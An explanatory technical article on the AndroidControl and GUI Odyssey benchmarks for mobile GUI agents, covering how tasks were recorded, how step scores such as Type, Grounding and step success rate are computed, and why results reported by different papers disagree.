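Poor labels probably explain only part of the difference. They should also make it harder to find a button that the instruction names, but with low-level instructions the model scored almost as well in other apps (85.0%) as in Google's (86.8%). The model's familiarity with Google's apps may matter more. A language model has probably read a lot about Gmail and Android's settings before any fine-tuning, and GPT-4, which had no AndroidControl training, also did better in Google's apps (45.6% against 28.7%).

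### What each instruction level tests

Low-level instructions leave the model little planning to do. Li and colleagues meant them to imitate a system in which one model plans the steps and another carries them out. Without these instructions, one model has to do both jobs.

With an accessibility tree, many low-level clicks need little more than matching words. Wang and colleagues trained a stripped-down model, without screenshots, that only compared the instruction and earlier actions with the text of each element. When it chose to click, it picked the right element 88.4% of the time with low-level instructions and 68.2% with high-level ones. The version that also used the screenshot scored 89.8% with low-level instructions. The stripped-down model did very badly on scrolling, waiting and going back, which have no text to match. Agents that work from screenshots alone have a harder job because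 they have to read and locate the text themselves.

The agent in *MagicGUI-RMS* (2026) made more errors with high-level instructions, mostly because it chose the wrong type of action more often. With low-level instructions, it chose the right type in 97.2% of steps and got the whole step right in 93.5%. With high-level instructions, these figures were 84.7% and 76.3%. The share of steps with the wrong action type therefore grew by 12.5 points, while the share with the right type but wrong details grew by 4.7, although the paper attributes the drop mainly to exact matching of the details.

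Some of those choices may well have worked on a real phone, but as *GUI-Libra* points out, offline checking counts only the annotator's action as correct. A low-level instruction describes that action to the model. The gap between the two scores therefore reflects how hard it is to guess the annotator's route as well as how hard it is to plan, so it overstates how bad models are at planning.

The low-level version also differs between papers. Li and colleagues include the overall goal with the step description, and *M²-Miner* (2026) defines the setting the same way. Wang and colleagues give their model only the step description. This makes the test somewhat harder, because the goal can help when a description is vague.

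### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers usually call the two versions AndroidControl-High and AndroidControl-Low. The main score is the step success rate, the share of steps where both the action type and its arguments are correct. Most of the 2025 figures below come from Wang and colleagues' survey of published results. The score for UI-Venus-Navi-72B comes from *OmegaUse* (2026). Zhang, Fu and colleagues present their model, MaP-7B, in *Towards Omni-dimensional GUI Agent Navigation with Masked Trajectory Prediction* (2026).

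| Model | Year | AndroidControl-High | AndroidControl-Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2S, fine-tuned (in-domain split) | 2024 | 70.8% | 83.2% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 2025 | 72.5% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2025 | 67.4% | 93.7% |
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 2025 | 77.2% | – |
| ScaleTrack-7B (800-step sample) | 2025 | 77.9% | 86.6% |
| MaP-7B | 2026 | 74.2% | 90.9% |
| MagicGUI-Agent | 2026 | 76.3% | 93.5% |
| OmegaUse | 2026 | 79.1% | – |

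OmegaUse has the highest score on AndroidControl-High, 79.1% in January 2026, about two points above UI-Venus-Navi-72B. On AndroidControl-Low, the best models of 2025 and 2026 are tied at about 93.6%. Some of the remaining errors come from mistakes in the dataset, which *AndroidControl-Curated* was made to correct. *Learning with Challenges* (2026) uses this corrected version.

No model leads on both versions. Qwen2.5-VL-72B has the best low-level score in the table and the worst high-level score, more than three points below the 2024 PaLM model. It follows a description of the next step very well but is much less likely to choose the annotator's step without one.

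Small differences between rows mean little, because the papers use different scoring rules and different sets of steps. Aguvis-7B, another model for operating software, scored 61.5% on High and 80.5% on Low in its developers' tests. Another team measured 54.2% on High and 89.4% on Low. Since one score fell and the other rose, the second test can't simply have been stricter or more lenient throughout.

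Training on AndroidControl makes a much larger difference. On the same 7,708 steps and under the same rules, OS-Atlas-7B scored 29.8% on High and 50.9% on Low without that training, and 71.2% and 85.2% with it. Some of the gain may come from learning the annotators' habits, such as when they waited for a page to load or how they opened an app. *UI-AGILE* (2025) reports 60.6% on High and 77.6% on Low for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 9,000 examples, and notes that one higher-scoring model's training data included AndroidControl. A model that scores 60% without such training may have more general skill than one that scores 70% with it.

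The commercial models in these comparisons are also badly out of date. Zhang and colleagues list GPT-4o at 20.8% on AndroidControl-High. It chose the right type of action in 66.3% of steps, but its grounding score was 0.0%, so almost all its credit came from actions that need no screen position. OpenAI's newer models are far better at finding targets, as their ScreenSpot-Pro scores show, and would probably do much better on AndroidControl too.

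## GUI Odyssey: long tasks across several apps

GUI Odyssey tests whether a model can carry a task from one app to another, such as looking up a fact in a browser and writing it into a document. Quanfeng Lu and colleagues released it in June 2024. In *GUIOdyssey* they argue that agents trained on single-app tasks do badly when a task needs several apps. The first version has 7,735 episodes, which use 201 apps in 1,399 combinations. Voxel51, which distributes a copy of the data, gives an average of 15.4 steps per episode, nearly three times AndroidControl's 5.5. GUI Odyssey therefore has about 119,000 recorded steps to AndroidControl's 84,000, from half as many episodes.

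### Writing and recording the tasks

The tasks fall into six types: general tools (such as changing a setting), information management, web shopping, media and entertainment, social sharing, and multi-app tasks. Multi-app tasks need at least three apps. One example is finding a recipe, saving it in a note-taking app and ordering the ingredients.

People worked with GPT-4 to write 91 templates for these tasks, according to *GUIOdyssey*. They turned each template into many tasks by changing the details, assigning different apps and having GPT-4 reword the result. Annotators then carried out the tasks on six emulated devices: a Pixel 7 Pro, a Pixel 8 Pro, a small phone, a medium phone, a Pixel Fold and a Pixel Tablet.

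In one 16-step episode on the tablet, the annotator opens Chrome, searches for the most important property of a triangle and copies part of the results. The annotator then returns to the home screen, opens Google Docs, pastes the text into a new document and types a heading. The home screen appears at steps 1 and 9, and the right app to open is Chrome the first time and Google Docs the second. A model that saw only the goal and the current screen could not tell which to open, so it needs some record of earlier steps.

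### When the instruction leaves out the app

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GUI Odyssey* shows that the first version stores each task in three forms. In the card's example, the first form is a template, "Search for the next {} and set a reminder." The second fills the gap with New York Fashion Week. The third is a longer instruction that also names the apps, DuckDuckGo for the search and TickTick for the reminder.

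Suppose this task takes 15 steps and the model receives only the short form. On the home screen it taps Chrome, a sensible place to search. The annotator had to use DuckDuckGo, so the tap scores zero if the two icons are far enough apart. The next recorded screen shows DuckDuckGo, and the model continues from there. When the home screen appears again, the model opens Google Calendar to set the reminder, but the annotator opened TickTick. Even if every other step matches, the model scores 13 out of 15 and fails the episode, although its choices would probably have worked on a real phone.

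The longer instruction makes both choices of app clear. How often GUI Odyssey penalises a reasonable app therefore depends on which form of the instruction the researchers gave the model. The examples in the later version's supplement all name their apps, so the problem is probably less common in tests that use those instructions.

However, a wrong app is not always a reasonable alternative. Zhang and colleagues show a task that involves adding the date of the Olympic opening ceremony to the calendar. At the seventh step, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B opened Chrome instead of the calendar, and two steps later it picked the wrong date, which would have made the result wrong on a live phone too.

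### The 2025 version

Lu and colleagues published a larger, revised dataset at a computer vision conference in October 2025. It has fewer app combinations than the original, so they must have removed or relabelled some of the old recordings.

| | First version (2024) | Published version (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 7,735 | 8,334 |
| Average steps | 15.4 | 15.3 |
| Apps | 201 | 212 |
| App combinations | 1,399 | 1,357 |
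| Random split, training to test | 3 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Task split, training to test | 9 to 1 | About 6 to 1 |
| Device kept for testing | Pixel Fold (1,262 episodes) | Pixel Tablet (1,381 episodes) |
| Low-level instructions | No | Yes |
| Boxes around clicked elements | No | Yes |

GPT-4o wrote the low-level instructions. For each step it received the goal, the recorded action and the screenshot, with a box marking any click location. AndroidControl's annotators described their own intentions before acting, whereas GPT-4o had to infer the intention behind each action afterwards. Some of its descriptions are odd, such as "Scroll to copy the related results" in the triangle episode, which seems to describe a drag that selects text.

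GPT-4o also added a description of each screen, a summary of progress so far and a reason for the next action. *GUIOdyssey* reports that training on all three raised the average score of OdysseyAgent, the paper's own model, from 63.60 to 66.74. Training on the reasons alone raised it to 66.23.

A notice on Hugging Face recommends the new version for all training and evaluation, but not all researchers have switched. *SE-GA* (May 2026) still describes the dataset as having 7,735 episodes. Mixing the versions can also make a test invalid. The new device split keeps the tablet for testing and trains on the other five devices, including the Pixel Fold, which was the old version's test device. A model trained on the new split and tested on the old one would therefore not be tested on an unseen device.

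### The Action Matching Score

GUI Odyssey's main measure, the Action Matching Score (AMS), is the share of steps where the model's action matches the recorded one:

$$\text{AMS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{k}_t = k_t \ \text{and}\ \hat{x}_t \approx x_t\right]$$

$N$ is the number of steps, $k_t$ is the recorded action type at step $t$ and $x_t$ is its argument, such as a position or text. Hats mark the model's predictions. The symbol $\approx$ means that the predicted argument is close enough to the recorded one, by a criterion that depends on the action type.

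| Action | What has to match besides the type |
|---|---|
| Click or long press | The position, to within 14% of the screen distance |
| Scroll | The direction: up, down, left or right |
| Type | The text, approximately |
| Home, back, recent apps, complete, impossible | Nothing |

The click limit comes from Android in the Wild, but the scroll rule is stricter than that benchmark's. The first version of GUI Odyssey stores some presses of the home, back and recent-apps keys as clicks, with the key's name in place of coordinates. A scoring program has to convert these first, or it will mark a correct key press as the wrong type of action.

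For typed text, AMS uses a measure based on edit distance, the number of single characters that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives a distance between 0 and 1:

$$d(\hat{s}, s) = \frac{\text{edits}(\hat{s}, s)}{\max(|\hat{s}|, |s|)}$$

Similarity is $1 - d$, and the threshold is 0.5. As described in 2024, AMS accepts text whose similarity is *below* 0.5, which would literally mean rejecting an exact copy and accepting text that doesn't match at all. The sensible reading is that the distance must be below 0.5, so the similarity must be above 0.5. The usual definition of this measure in research on reading text from images also applies the threshold to the distance.

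In the triangle episode, the annotator typed "the most important property of triangle", which is 39 characters long. If a model left out "the" and added "a" before "triangle", the text would differ by six edits, giving a distance of 6/39, or about 0.15, and would pass. It would fail AndroidControl's original rule, which requires identical text. "Triangle properties" would fail both rules, since the difference in length alone requires 20 edits, but the search would probably find the same pages.

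The text rule can also accept mistakes that matter. "Meeting at 6" and "Meeting at 8" differ by one character out of 12, so a reminder for the wrong hour would count as correct.

The 2025 version keeps the 14% limit for clicks and also uses boxes drawn by SAM2, a model that separates the objects in an image. If a click can pass on either test, as in Android in the Wild, the boxes mainly help with wide elements. In one example from the supplement, the recorded click is at (675, 374) on a screen scaled from 0 to 1,000 in each direction. The element's box runs from 528 to 736 across. A click at (530, 374) would be 145 units away, just over the limit of 140, but still inside the box.

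### Four ways to split the data

Lu and colleagues split the episodes in four ways and train a new copy of their model for each. The random split tests the model on episodes similar to those it was trained on. The task split reserves some of the templates for testing, and the device split reserves all episodes from one device.

For the app split, GUI Odyssey sorted the apps into 25 categories, chose a few of the least used from each, and moved every episode that used any of them into the test set. The rest of such an episode may take place in a familiar app such as Chrome, so some steps in the "unseen app" test aren't in unseen apps.

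OdysseyAgent is a fine-tuned version of Qwen-VL, the same general-purpose model that SeeClick was built on. At each step it receives the current screenshot and the four previous screenshots and actions, and an added component compresses the old screenshots. The table gives its AMS with high-level instructions. The middle column is the closest comparison with the 2024 model, because neither model was trained on GPT-4o's descriptions and reasons.

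| Test split | First version | Published version | Published version, with GPT-4o's annotations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.25 | 75.79 | 78.24 |
| Unseen tasks | 55.76 | 54.36 | 56.19 |
| Unseen device | 68.23 | 61.20 | 66.63 |
| Unseen apps | 62.64 | 63.03 | 65.89 |
| Average | 65.22 | 63.60 | 66.74 |

The model scored lowest on unseen tasks in both versions, about 20 points below the random split. New apps lowered its score less than new kinds of task did, perhaps because some of the apps in those episodes were familiar.

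The seven-point fall on the unseen device is due almost entirely to the choice of device. The published version of *GUIOdyssey* also reports scores with each of the six devices in turn kept for testing. OdysseyAgent scored 67.67 on the Pixel Fold, close to its 68.23 in 2024, and 61.20 on the tablet. It scored 75.91 on the Pixel 7 Pro, as high as on the random split, so an unfamiliar phone does not always lower the score. Lu and colleagues attribute the low tablet score to the different layout of tablet screens.

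Another experiment compared the two levels of instruction. A copy of OdysseyAgent trained only on low-level instructions scored 86.88 when tested on them, but 29.39 when given only the goal. A copy trained only on goals transferred much better, scoring 75.79 on goals and 71.26 on low-level instructions. These results are consistent with low-level training teaching a model to follow descriptions but not to choose the next step. Training on both gave the best results at both levels, with 78.96 on goals and 88.84 on low-level instructions.

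Evidence that training on cross-app recordings helps with single-app tasks is weaker. After training on 50,000 steps from AndroidControl, OdysseyAgent averaged 59.25 on that benchmark. Adding 50,000 steps from GUI Odyssey raised the average to 59.88, while adding the same number from Android in the Wild lowered it to 57.50. A gain of 0.63 points is very small for twice the training data, though Lu and colleagues conclude that complex cross-app tasks can benefit single-app ones.

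### Scores in 2025 and 2026

General-purpose models did badly at first. On the published version's random split, *GUIOdyssey* reports scores of 13.19 for GPT-4o and 15.80 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any training on the dataset. Claude's score more than doubled, to 32.88, with OmniParser, a tool that puts numbered tags on the elements of a screenshot. Claude could then name a tag instead of working out coordinates, so the improvement means that much of its difficulty was in grounding. As with AndroidControl, newer commercial models would probably do far better.

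MAI-UI-32B, a GUI agent with 32 billion parameters, has the highest score in the table below, at 83.4%. Its developers' *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) calls this a new state of the art. SecAgent's score comes from *SecAgent* (2026), and the scores for the other developers' models come from Wizwand's *Mobile Use Navigation on GUI Odyssey static offline benchmark*, a page that collects published results.

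| Model | Date of the result | GUI Odyssey |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | December 2025 | 67.9% |
| UI-Venus-72B | December 2025 | 72.4% |
| MAI-UI-2B | December 2025 | 72.6% |
| OdysseyAgent | December 2025 | 73.7% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | December 2025 | 75.0% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | December 2025 | 76.8% |
| MAI-UI-8B | December 2025 | 80.1% |
| MAI-UI-32B | December 2025 | 83.4% |
| SecAgent (3 billion parameters) | March 2026 | 74.3% |

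OdysseyAgent, built in 2024 on an old and fairly small model, scores higher than UI-Venus-72B. It was trained on GUI Odyssey's recordings, which probably gives it a large advantage, as the same kind of training did for OS-Atlas-7B on AndroidControl.

The rows are only roughly comparable. The MAI-UI report calls its measure an "exact match score", which may not follow the same rules as AMS, and *SecAgent* notes that papers use different evaluation versions of GUI Odyssey.

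MAI-UI-32B scores higher on GUI Odyssey than on AndroidControl-High (83.4% versus 75.5%), even though GUI Odyssey's tasks are much longer. These scores are step-level, so they don't fall just because a task has more steps.

### Limits of the recordings

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that an emulator can't make a real payment or take a real photograph, and that they simplified some tasks to make recording practical. Their software also supported only Google devices, so the dataset includes no Samsung or Xiaomi phones, whose versions of Android have different menus and settings.

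The GUI Odyssey paper describes open-ended tasks as another weakness of the benchmark, because each recording shows only one route. A live test to address this was in development in 2024.

The recorded answer can even be to give up. In one episode, the annotator had to plan a trip to New York with the social media app Threads and then book somewhere to stay on Booking.com. They searched Threads for "New York City, USA itinerary", found no results and ended the task as impossible at step 6. On a live phone, a capable agent would probably try a shorter search. GUI Odyssey would mark that attempt wrong, because the only action it accepts on that screen is "impossible".

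## Action type, grounding and step success: how the shared scores are computed

AndroidControl and GUI Odyssey came with different scoring rules, but many later papers report results on both under the same three headings: Type, Grounding and step success rate (step SR). Type is how often the model picks the right kind of action, Grounding is how often its taps land in the right place, and step SR is how often the whole step is right. Papers often differ in how they calculate these scores.

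Later papers have reused the layout and some of the numbers from the October 2024 evaluation of OS-Atlas. Wu and colleagues tested models on 7,708 AndroidControl steps, once with low-level instructions and once with only the goal. On GUI Odyssey they used all four test splits, which have between 17,455 and 29,414 steps each, and reported the plain average of the four scores. They tested some models zero-shot (without fine-tuning on the benchmark) and others after fine-tuning on it.

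### Three scores from ten steps

Suppose a model predicts the action for each of ten recorded steps, seven of which are clicks. It predicts a click for six of those seven and a scroll for the other, and four of its six clicks land on the right element. On the remaining three steps, it types the wrong text, scrolls correctly and ends the task correctly.

| Recorded action | Steps | Right type | Right type and arguments |
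|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Type text | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scroll | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| End of task | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 6 |

Type and step SR both use all ten steps as the denominator:

$$\text{Type} = \frac{\text{steps with the right action type}}{\text{all steps}} = \frac{9}{10} = 90\%$$

$$\text{step SR} = \frac{\text{steps with the right type and arguments}}{\text{all steps}} = \frac{6}{10} = 60\%$$

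Grounding covers only the clicks, but there are two ways to count them. A program can divide by all the recorded clicks, so that the click the model answered with a scroll counts as a failure. Or it can divide by the clicks that the model recognised as clicks:

$$\text{Grounding} = \frac{\text{clicks in the right place}}{\text{recorded clicks}} = \frac{4}{7} \approx 57\%$$

$$\text{Grounding} = \frac{\text{clicks in the right place}}{\text{recorded clicks answered with a click}} = \frac{4}{6} \approx 67\%$$

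Both measures are reasonable. Dividing by all recorded clicks gives the share of click steps the model gets right, while dividing by only the clicks it recognised measures its aim separately from its choice of action.

### Which clicks count

The OS-Atlas paper has an appendix on its metrics, but the appendix doesn't give the denominator for Grounding. The published scores contain a clue. If missed clicks count as failures, every success in the Grounding column is also a successful step. Clicks in the right place then make up a share of all steps equal to the share of clicks times Grounding, and step SR can't be lower than that:

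$$\text{share of clicks} \times \text{Grounding} \le \text{step SR}$$

OS-Atlas-4B scored 49.51% on Grounding and 22.77% on step SR in the zero-shot test on AndroidControl-High. If Grounding were divided by all click steps, clicks could make up at most 46% of the steps (22.77 divided by 49.51). But clicks and long presses make up about 60% of AndroidControl's recorded test steps. If the 7,708 steps come from that set, the share would be at least 56% even if every step left out was a click. So Wu and colleagues probably divided only by the clicks that the model recognised as clicks.

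The same check works on other papers. *ScaleTrack* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists Aria-UI, a model built mainly for grounding, at 43.2% Grounding and 10.2% step SR on AndroidControl-High. If the Grounding score included missed clicks, clicks could make up no more than 24% of the steps, which is far too low.

*Don't Act Blindly* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives a third formula for grounding, which counts correct click positions and correct typed text, then divides by all steps. In the ten-step example this gives four out of ten, or 40%. The paper's own results don't fit the formula. The paper reports that UI-TARS-7B got 45.3% of click steps and 35.8% of typing steps right on AndroidControl-High, so the formula can't give more than 45.3%, but the main table lists the model's Grounding as 60.6%. Counting only the clicks the model recognised gives another figure, 51.4%.

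Because Grounding is divided by recognised clicks, a model can improve and get a lower Grounding score. If the model in the example correctly predicts a click for the seventh click step but taps the wrong button, Type rises from 90% to 100%, Grounding falls from 67% to 57%, and step SR stays at 60%.

Something like this may have happened with ScaleTrack-7B. Its developers trained it not only to predict the next action but also to work out which earlier action had led to the current screen. On AndroidControl-Low, the extra training raised Type by 1.8 points and lowered Grounding by 0.7, while step SR stayed at 86.6%. The test had only 800 steps, so the 0.7-point drop in Grounding amounts to a few clicks and could also be chance.

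### How close a click has to be

Wu and colleagues did not have a bounding box for every target, so they accept a click within 14% of the screen width of the recorded point. The OS-Atlas scores on AndroidControl therefore use a different rule from the benchmark's original one, which requires a click inside the target's box.

"Within 14%" can mean two things. For a screen of width $W$ and height $H$, let $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ be the horizontal and vertical distances between the two points in pixels. The program can compare the distance in pixels with the screen width:

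$$\sqrt{\Delta x^2 + \Delta y^2} \le 0.14\,W$$

Or it can first rescale both sides of the screen to the same length, as many models do with their coordinates:

$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta x}{W}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta y}{H}\right)^2} \le 0.14$$

On a 1080 × 2400 pixel phone screen, the pixel version accepts a circle with a radius of about 151 pixels. The rescaled version accepts an ellipse that extends about 151 pixels to each side but 336 pixels up and down, because the screen is taller than it is wide.

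| Click rule | Accepted area on a 1080 × 2400 screen |
|---|---|
| Exactly the recorded point | One pixel |
| Inside the box of a 96 × 96 icon | 0.36% |
| Within 14% of the screen width | 2.8% |
| Within 14% after rescaling both sides | 6.2% |

For the small icon, the 14% rule accepts an area about 8 times as large as the icon, or about 17 times in the rescaled version. Suppose the target is one row in a list of 150-pixel-high rows, and the annotator tapped the middle of it. A tap on the middle of the next row is 150 pixels away and passes both versions. A tap two rows away is 300 pixels off and still passes the rescaled version. On a live phone, either tap would open the wrong item.

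On wide elements such as search bars, however, the 14% rule can be stricter than the box.

Accepting only the recorded point would be much stricter. Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025), in *AndroidControl-Curated*, describe this as the typical rule in earlier benchmarks, with a tolerance that is often zero:

$$\lVert \hat{p} - p \rVert \le \tau$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the predicted point, $p$ the recorded one and $\tau$ the tolerance. They instead test whether the click falls inside the smallest interface element that contains the recorded point. Their description doesn't fit the benchmarks' original rules, since AndroidControl already used element boxes and GUI Odyssey allowed a 14% tolerance. It may fit some evaluation code that other teams wrote later.

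Click rules can also differ within a single paper. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, October 2026) counts a click as correct for Grounding if it lies within 14% of the screen width, but for step SR the click must fall inside the target's box. A tap just beside a button therefore counts as correct for Grounding but not for step SR.

In the ten-step example, if one of the two clicks that missed their boxes had landed only 100 pixels from the recorded point, grounding would rise to 71% or 83%, depending on the denominator, but step SR would stay at 60%. A reader who assumed the same rule for both scores would conclude that the model was good at aiming and bad at other parts of the task, when one of the failed steps was a click that narrowly missed its box.

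### Typed text, app names and scrolls

For typed text, Wu and colleagues use the F1 score, a common measure of overlap between two texts. Counted in words, it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{|\hat{s}| + |s|}$$

where $m$ is the number of words the two texts share, $|\hat{s}|$ is the length of the model's text and $|s|$ that of the recorded text. The score is 1 when the texts contain the same words and 0 when they share none. A typing step passes if the score is above 0.5. The appendix doesn't specify whether the units are words or characters, but words are the usual choice.

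Counting shared words ignores their order. If the annotator typed "flights from Paris to Rome" and the model types "flights from Rome to Paris", the F1 score is 1, although the search would find the wrong flights. The score can also be too low for short texts. "Pizzas" and "pizza" are different words, so the score is 0, even though both searches would probably find the same restaurants. They would count as a match under GUI Odyssey's rule, which compares characters.

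OS-Atlas also applies the text rule to app names. If the recorded answer is Google Play Books and a model opens Google Play Games, two of the three words match, so the step scores 0.67 and passes. AndroidControl's original rule would reject this step. Yu and colleagues' rule would too if they treat app names like typed text, which has to match the annotation.

*Don't Act Blindly* also appears to be stricter than the original AndroidControl rule, because it gives no credit for tapping an app's icon instead of using "open app". None of the nine models in its breakdown by action got more than 2.8% of the "open app" steps right, and according to the paper, most models predicted a click instead. Under the original rule, PaLM 2S got 79.9% of "open app" steps right with high-level instructions. However, it had learned when to use "open app" through fine-tuning on AndroidControl's demonstrations,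 so the rule accounts for only part of the difference.

A scroll counts as correct if its direction matches the reference, but "scroll down" can mean that the finger moves down or that the view moves down the page, which are opposite gestures. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCPM-GUI*, found that UI-TARS and their own model define the directions in opposite ways, so their program reverses UI-TARS's scroll directions before scoring them. Without that conversion, a model that uses the opposite convention could scroll correctly every time and score zero on scrolls.

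When OS-Atlas was given low-level instructions on AndroidControl, they reversed its predicted direction because it was often the opposite of the one in the instruction. They left the direction unchanged when the model was given only the goal. They report a step SR of 67.3% for OS-Atlas-7B on AndroidControl-Low, while Wu and colleagues report a zero-shot result of 50.9%. Both teams report a Type score of 73.0%.

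When Type stays the same and step SR rises by 16 points, the likely cause is a change in how arguments are scored. Reversing the scroll directions would have this effect, but it would explain the whole gap only if about one step in six were a scroll that the first evaluation marked wrong. A more lenient rule for clicks or text may also have contributed.

The type score also depends on the list of action types. *AgentCPM-GUI* treats a tap and a long press as the same basic action, distinguished by duration, while other formats treat them as separate types. A model that taps where the annotator pressed and held could get the type right under one list and wrong under another, although it fails the whole step either way. Wu and colleagues merged action names such as "tap" and "click" across their training sets, which reduced the number of types from 17 to 10.

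### When the scores disagree

Step SR combines the clicks with everything else. If $c$ is the share of steps that are clicks, $r$ the share of those that the model recognises, $g$ its Grounding on the recognised clicks and $s$ its success rate on the other steps, then

$$\text{step SR} = c\,r\,g + (1-c)\,s$$

as long as both columns use the same click rule. The ten-step example has $c = 0.7$, $r = 6/7$, $g = 4/6$ and $s = 2/3$. The clicks contribute 40 points and the other steps 20.

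A model can therefore have a high Grounding score and a low step SR. Huang and colleagues report that Aria-UI has 86.8% Grounding but only 36.5% step SR on GUI Odyssey. If both figures come from the same run, the model usually clicks in the right place but often chooses the wrong type of action or gets the details of other actions wrong. A Type score would help distinguish these errors, but the table has none for Aria-UI. Because Aria-UI is mainly a grounding model, its developers may instead have measured Grounding in a separate test that told the model what to click.

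Step SR can also be higher than Grounding. On AndroidControl-High, ScaleTrack-7B scores 72.8% on Grounding and 77.9% on step SR. UI-TARS-7B scores higher on Grounding (80.5%) but lower on step SR (72.5%). ScaleTrack-7B makes up for its lower Grounding score by choosing the correct action type more often, 89.2% of the time compared with 83.7% for UI-TARS-7B.

A model with a Grounding score of zero can still earn credit for steps that aren't clicks. Clicks are about 60% of the steps in AndroidControl-High, so such a model could reach a step SR of about 40%. Taken at face value, GPT-4o's 0.0% Grounding and 20.8% step SR in Huang and colleagues' table mean that it got about half of the non-click steps right.

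Improving one score can lower another. Yu and colleagues had an agent propose three possible actions at each step and trained a second model to choose one. With GPT-5.6 as the agent, this raised Type on AndroidControl from 71.9% to 75.6% but lowered grounding from 60.5% to 58.8% and step SR from 59.8% to 58.5%. The second model can choose a different action but can't correct that action's coordinates. With the other three agents tested, both Type and step SR rose on AndroidControl.

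### GPT-4o: 30.9% or 0.0%

Wu and colleagues measured GPT-4o's Grounding on AndroidControl-High at 30.9% in the OS-Atlas evaluation, while the ScaleTrack table lists 0.0%. The two papers report similar step SRs for it, 21.2% and 20.8%, but this agreement is misleading. If GPT-4o recognised 70% of the clicks and hit the target on 30.9% of those, clicks would supply about 13 of the 21 points in the OS-Atlas evaluation and none in the ScaleTrack table. Its success rate on the other steps would then be more than twice as high in ScaleTrack as in OS-Atlas.

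An exact zero is hard to believe as a measure of GPT-4o's aim. The model locates nearly a fifth of the targets in ScreenSpot, and the 14% rule accepts clicks in at least 2.8% of the screen around most targets, so even random clicks would succeed a few times in several hundred. GPT-4o may have given coordinates on a different scale from the one the scoring program used, or given none at all. The program may also have accepted only the exact recorded point.

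The ScaleTrack table may also contain a copying error. On AndroidControl-Low, it gives GPT-4o and Claude the same three scores: 74.3%, 0.0% and 19.4%. Two different models are unlikely to match in every column. After rounding, the Type score is also the same as the one Wu and colleagues reported for GPT-4o.

*AgentCPM-GUI* repeats some of these numbers, including 20.8% for GPT-4o and 12.5% for Claude on AndroidControl-High. The team states that it ran all the baseline tests itself. For these commercial models, however, a shared earlier source seems more likely, so the matching numbers may not be independent measurements.

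GPT-4o's results on GUI Odyssey vary even more. Huang and colleagues list 3.3%, Wu and colleagues 5.4%, and *AgentCPM-GUI* 20.4%. The benchmark's developers reported 13.19 on their Action Matching Score.

### UI-TARS-7B: 87.0%, 67.9% or 52.0%

UI-TARS-7B has three very different step scores on GUI Odyssey. The table below shows them next to its AndroidControl-High scores and includes two other models whose scores help narrow down the causes.

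| Model and benchmark | *ScaleTrack* | *AgentCPM-GUI* | *Don't Act Blindly* |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B, GUI Odyssey | 87.0% | 67.9% | 52.0% |
| UI-TARS-7B, AndroidControl-High | 72.5% | 74.4% | 47.7% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B, GUI Odyssey | – | 75.0% | 47.8% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B, AndroidControl-High | – | 69.2% | 34.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GUI Odyssey | – | 46.3% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, AndroidControl-High | – | 62.9% | 42.8% |

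*ScaleTrack* and *AgentCPM-GUI* report nearly the same score for UI-TARS-7B on AndroidControl-High, but their scores for it on GUI Odyssey differ by 19 points. If one team had used a weaker version of the model or a generally bad prompt, its scores should have been lower on both benchmarks. The cause is more likely specific to GUI Odyssey, such as the choice of test episodes, the conversion of its actions or the matching rule.

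Different test episodes may explain the discrepancy. Huang and colleagues describe a random sample of 500 episodes from the first version of GUI Odyssey. But their row for OS-Atlas-7B matches, after rounding, the fine-tuned result that Wu and colleagues obtained from all four splits. Some of the rows evidently come from other papers rather than from the 500 episodes, and the 87.0% for UI-TARS-7B may too. *AgentCPM-GUI* marks its OS-Atlas result on GUI Odyssey as not comparable with the others because OS-Atlas used different training and test splits.

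*Don't Act Blindly* reports GUI Odyssey scores that are 16 points lower than those in *AgentCPM-GUI* for UI-TARS-7B and 27 points lower for AgentCPM-GUI-8B, but two points higher for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model. A stricter matching rule alone should have lowered all three scores.

The prompts are a better explanation for that pattern. UI-TARS and AgentCPM-GUI were trained to answer in their own formats, and they may do badly when a test requires a different format or parses their answers incorrectly. *AgentCPM-GUI* gives each model a prompt in that model's own format and translates the answer. The best model in *Don't Act Blindly* is a further-trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so that paper's test format may have suited Qwen better. This is only an inference from three models, and the two papers may also have used different GUI Odyssey episodes.

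On AndroidControl-High, all three models score at least 20 points lower in *Don't Act Blindly*, so a stricter rule probably contributed. The almost complete failure on "open app" steps would explain some of the loss. The data may differ too. The paper describes about 15,000 training episodes and 2,500 test episodes, but AndroidControl has only 15,283 recordings, 1,543 of them for testing.

The model version is harder to rule out, because all three tables list the model only as UI-TARS-7B, which doesn't identify a specific set of weights. A different version could explain low scores on both benchmarks, as in *Don't Act Blindly*, better than a gap on only one. Identifying the cause would require repeating another paper's test with a single setting changed, and none of the three papers does this.

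Newer commercial models have similar gaps. *Don't Act Blindly* lists GPT-5.1 at 23.1% on AndroidControl-High, about the same as GPT-4o in 2024. Yu and colleagues list GPT-5.6 at 59.8% on AndroidControl. GPT-5.6 is probably the better model, but Yu and colleagues also say they gave their agents the accessibility tree along with the screenshot, which makes targets easier to find.

### AndroidControl in OS-Atlas's training data

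Wu and colleagues describe their zero-shot tests as out of distribution, meaning that the test material differs from the training data, but this is only partly true for AndroidControl. OS-Atlas was trained first to locate elements on screens (grounding) and then to choose actions. The action training excluded AndroidControl, but the grounding training included 47,658 examples from AndroidControl's training set.

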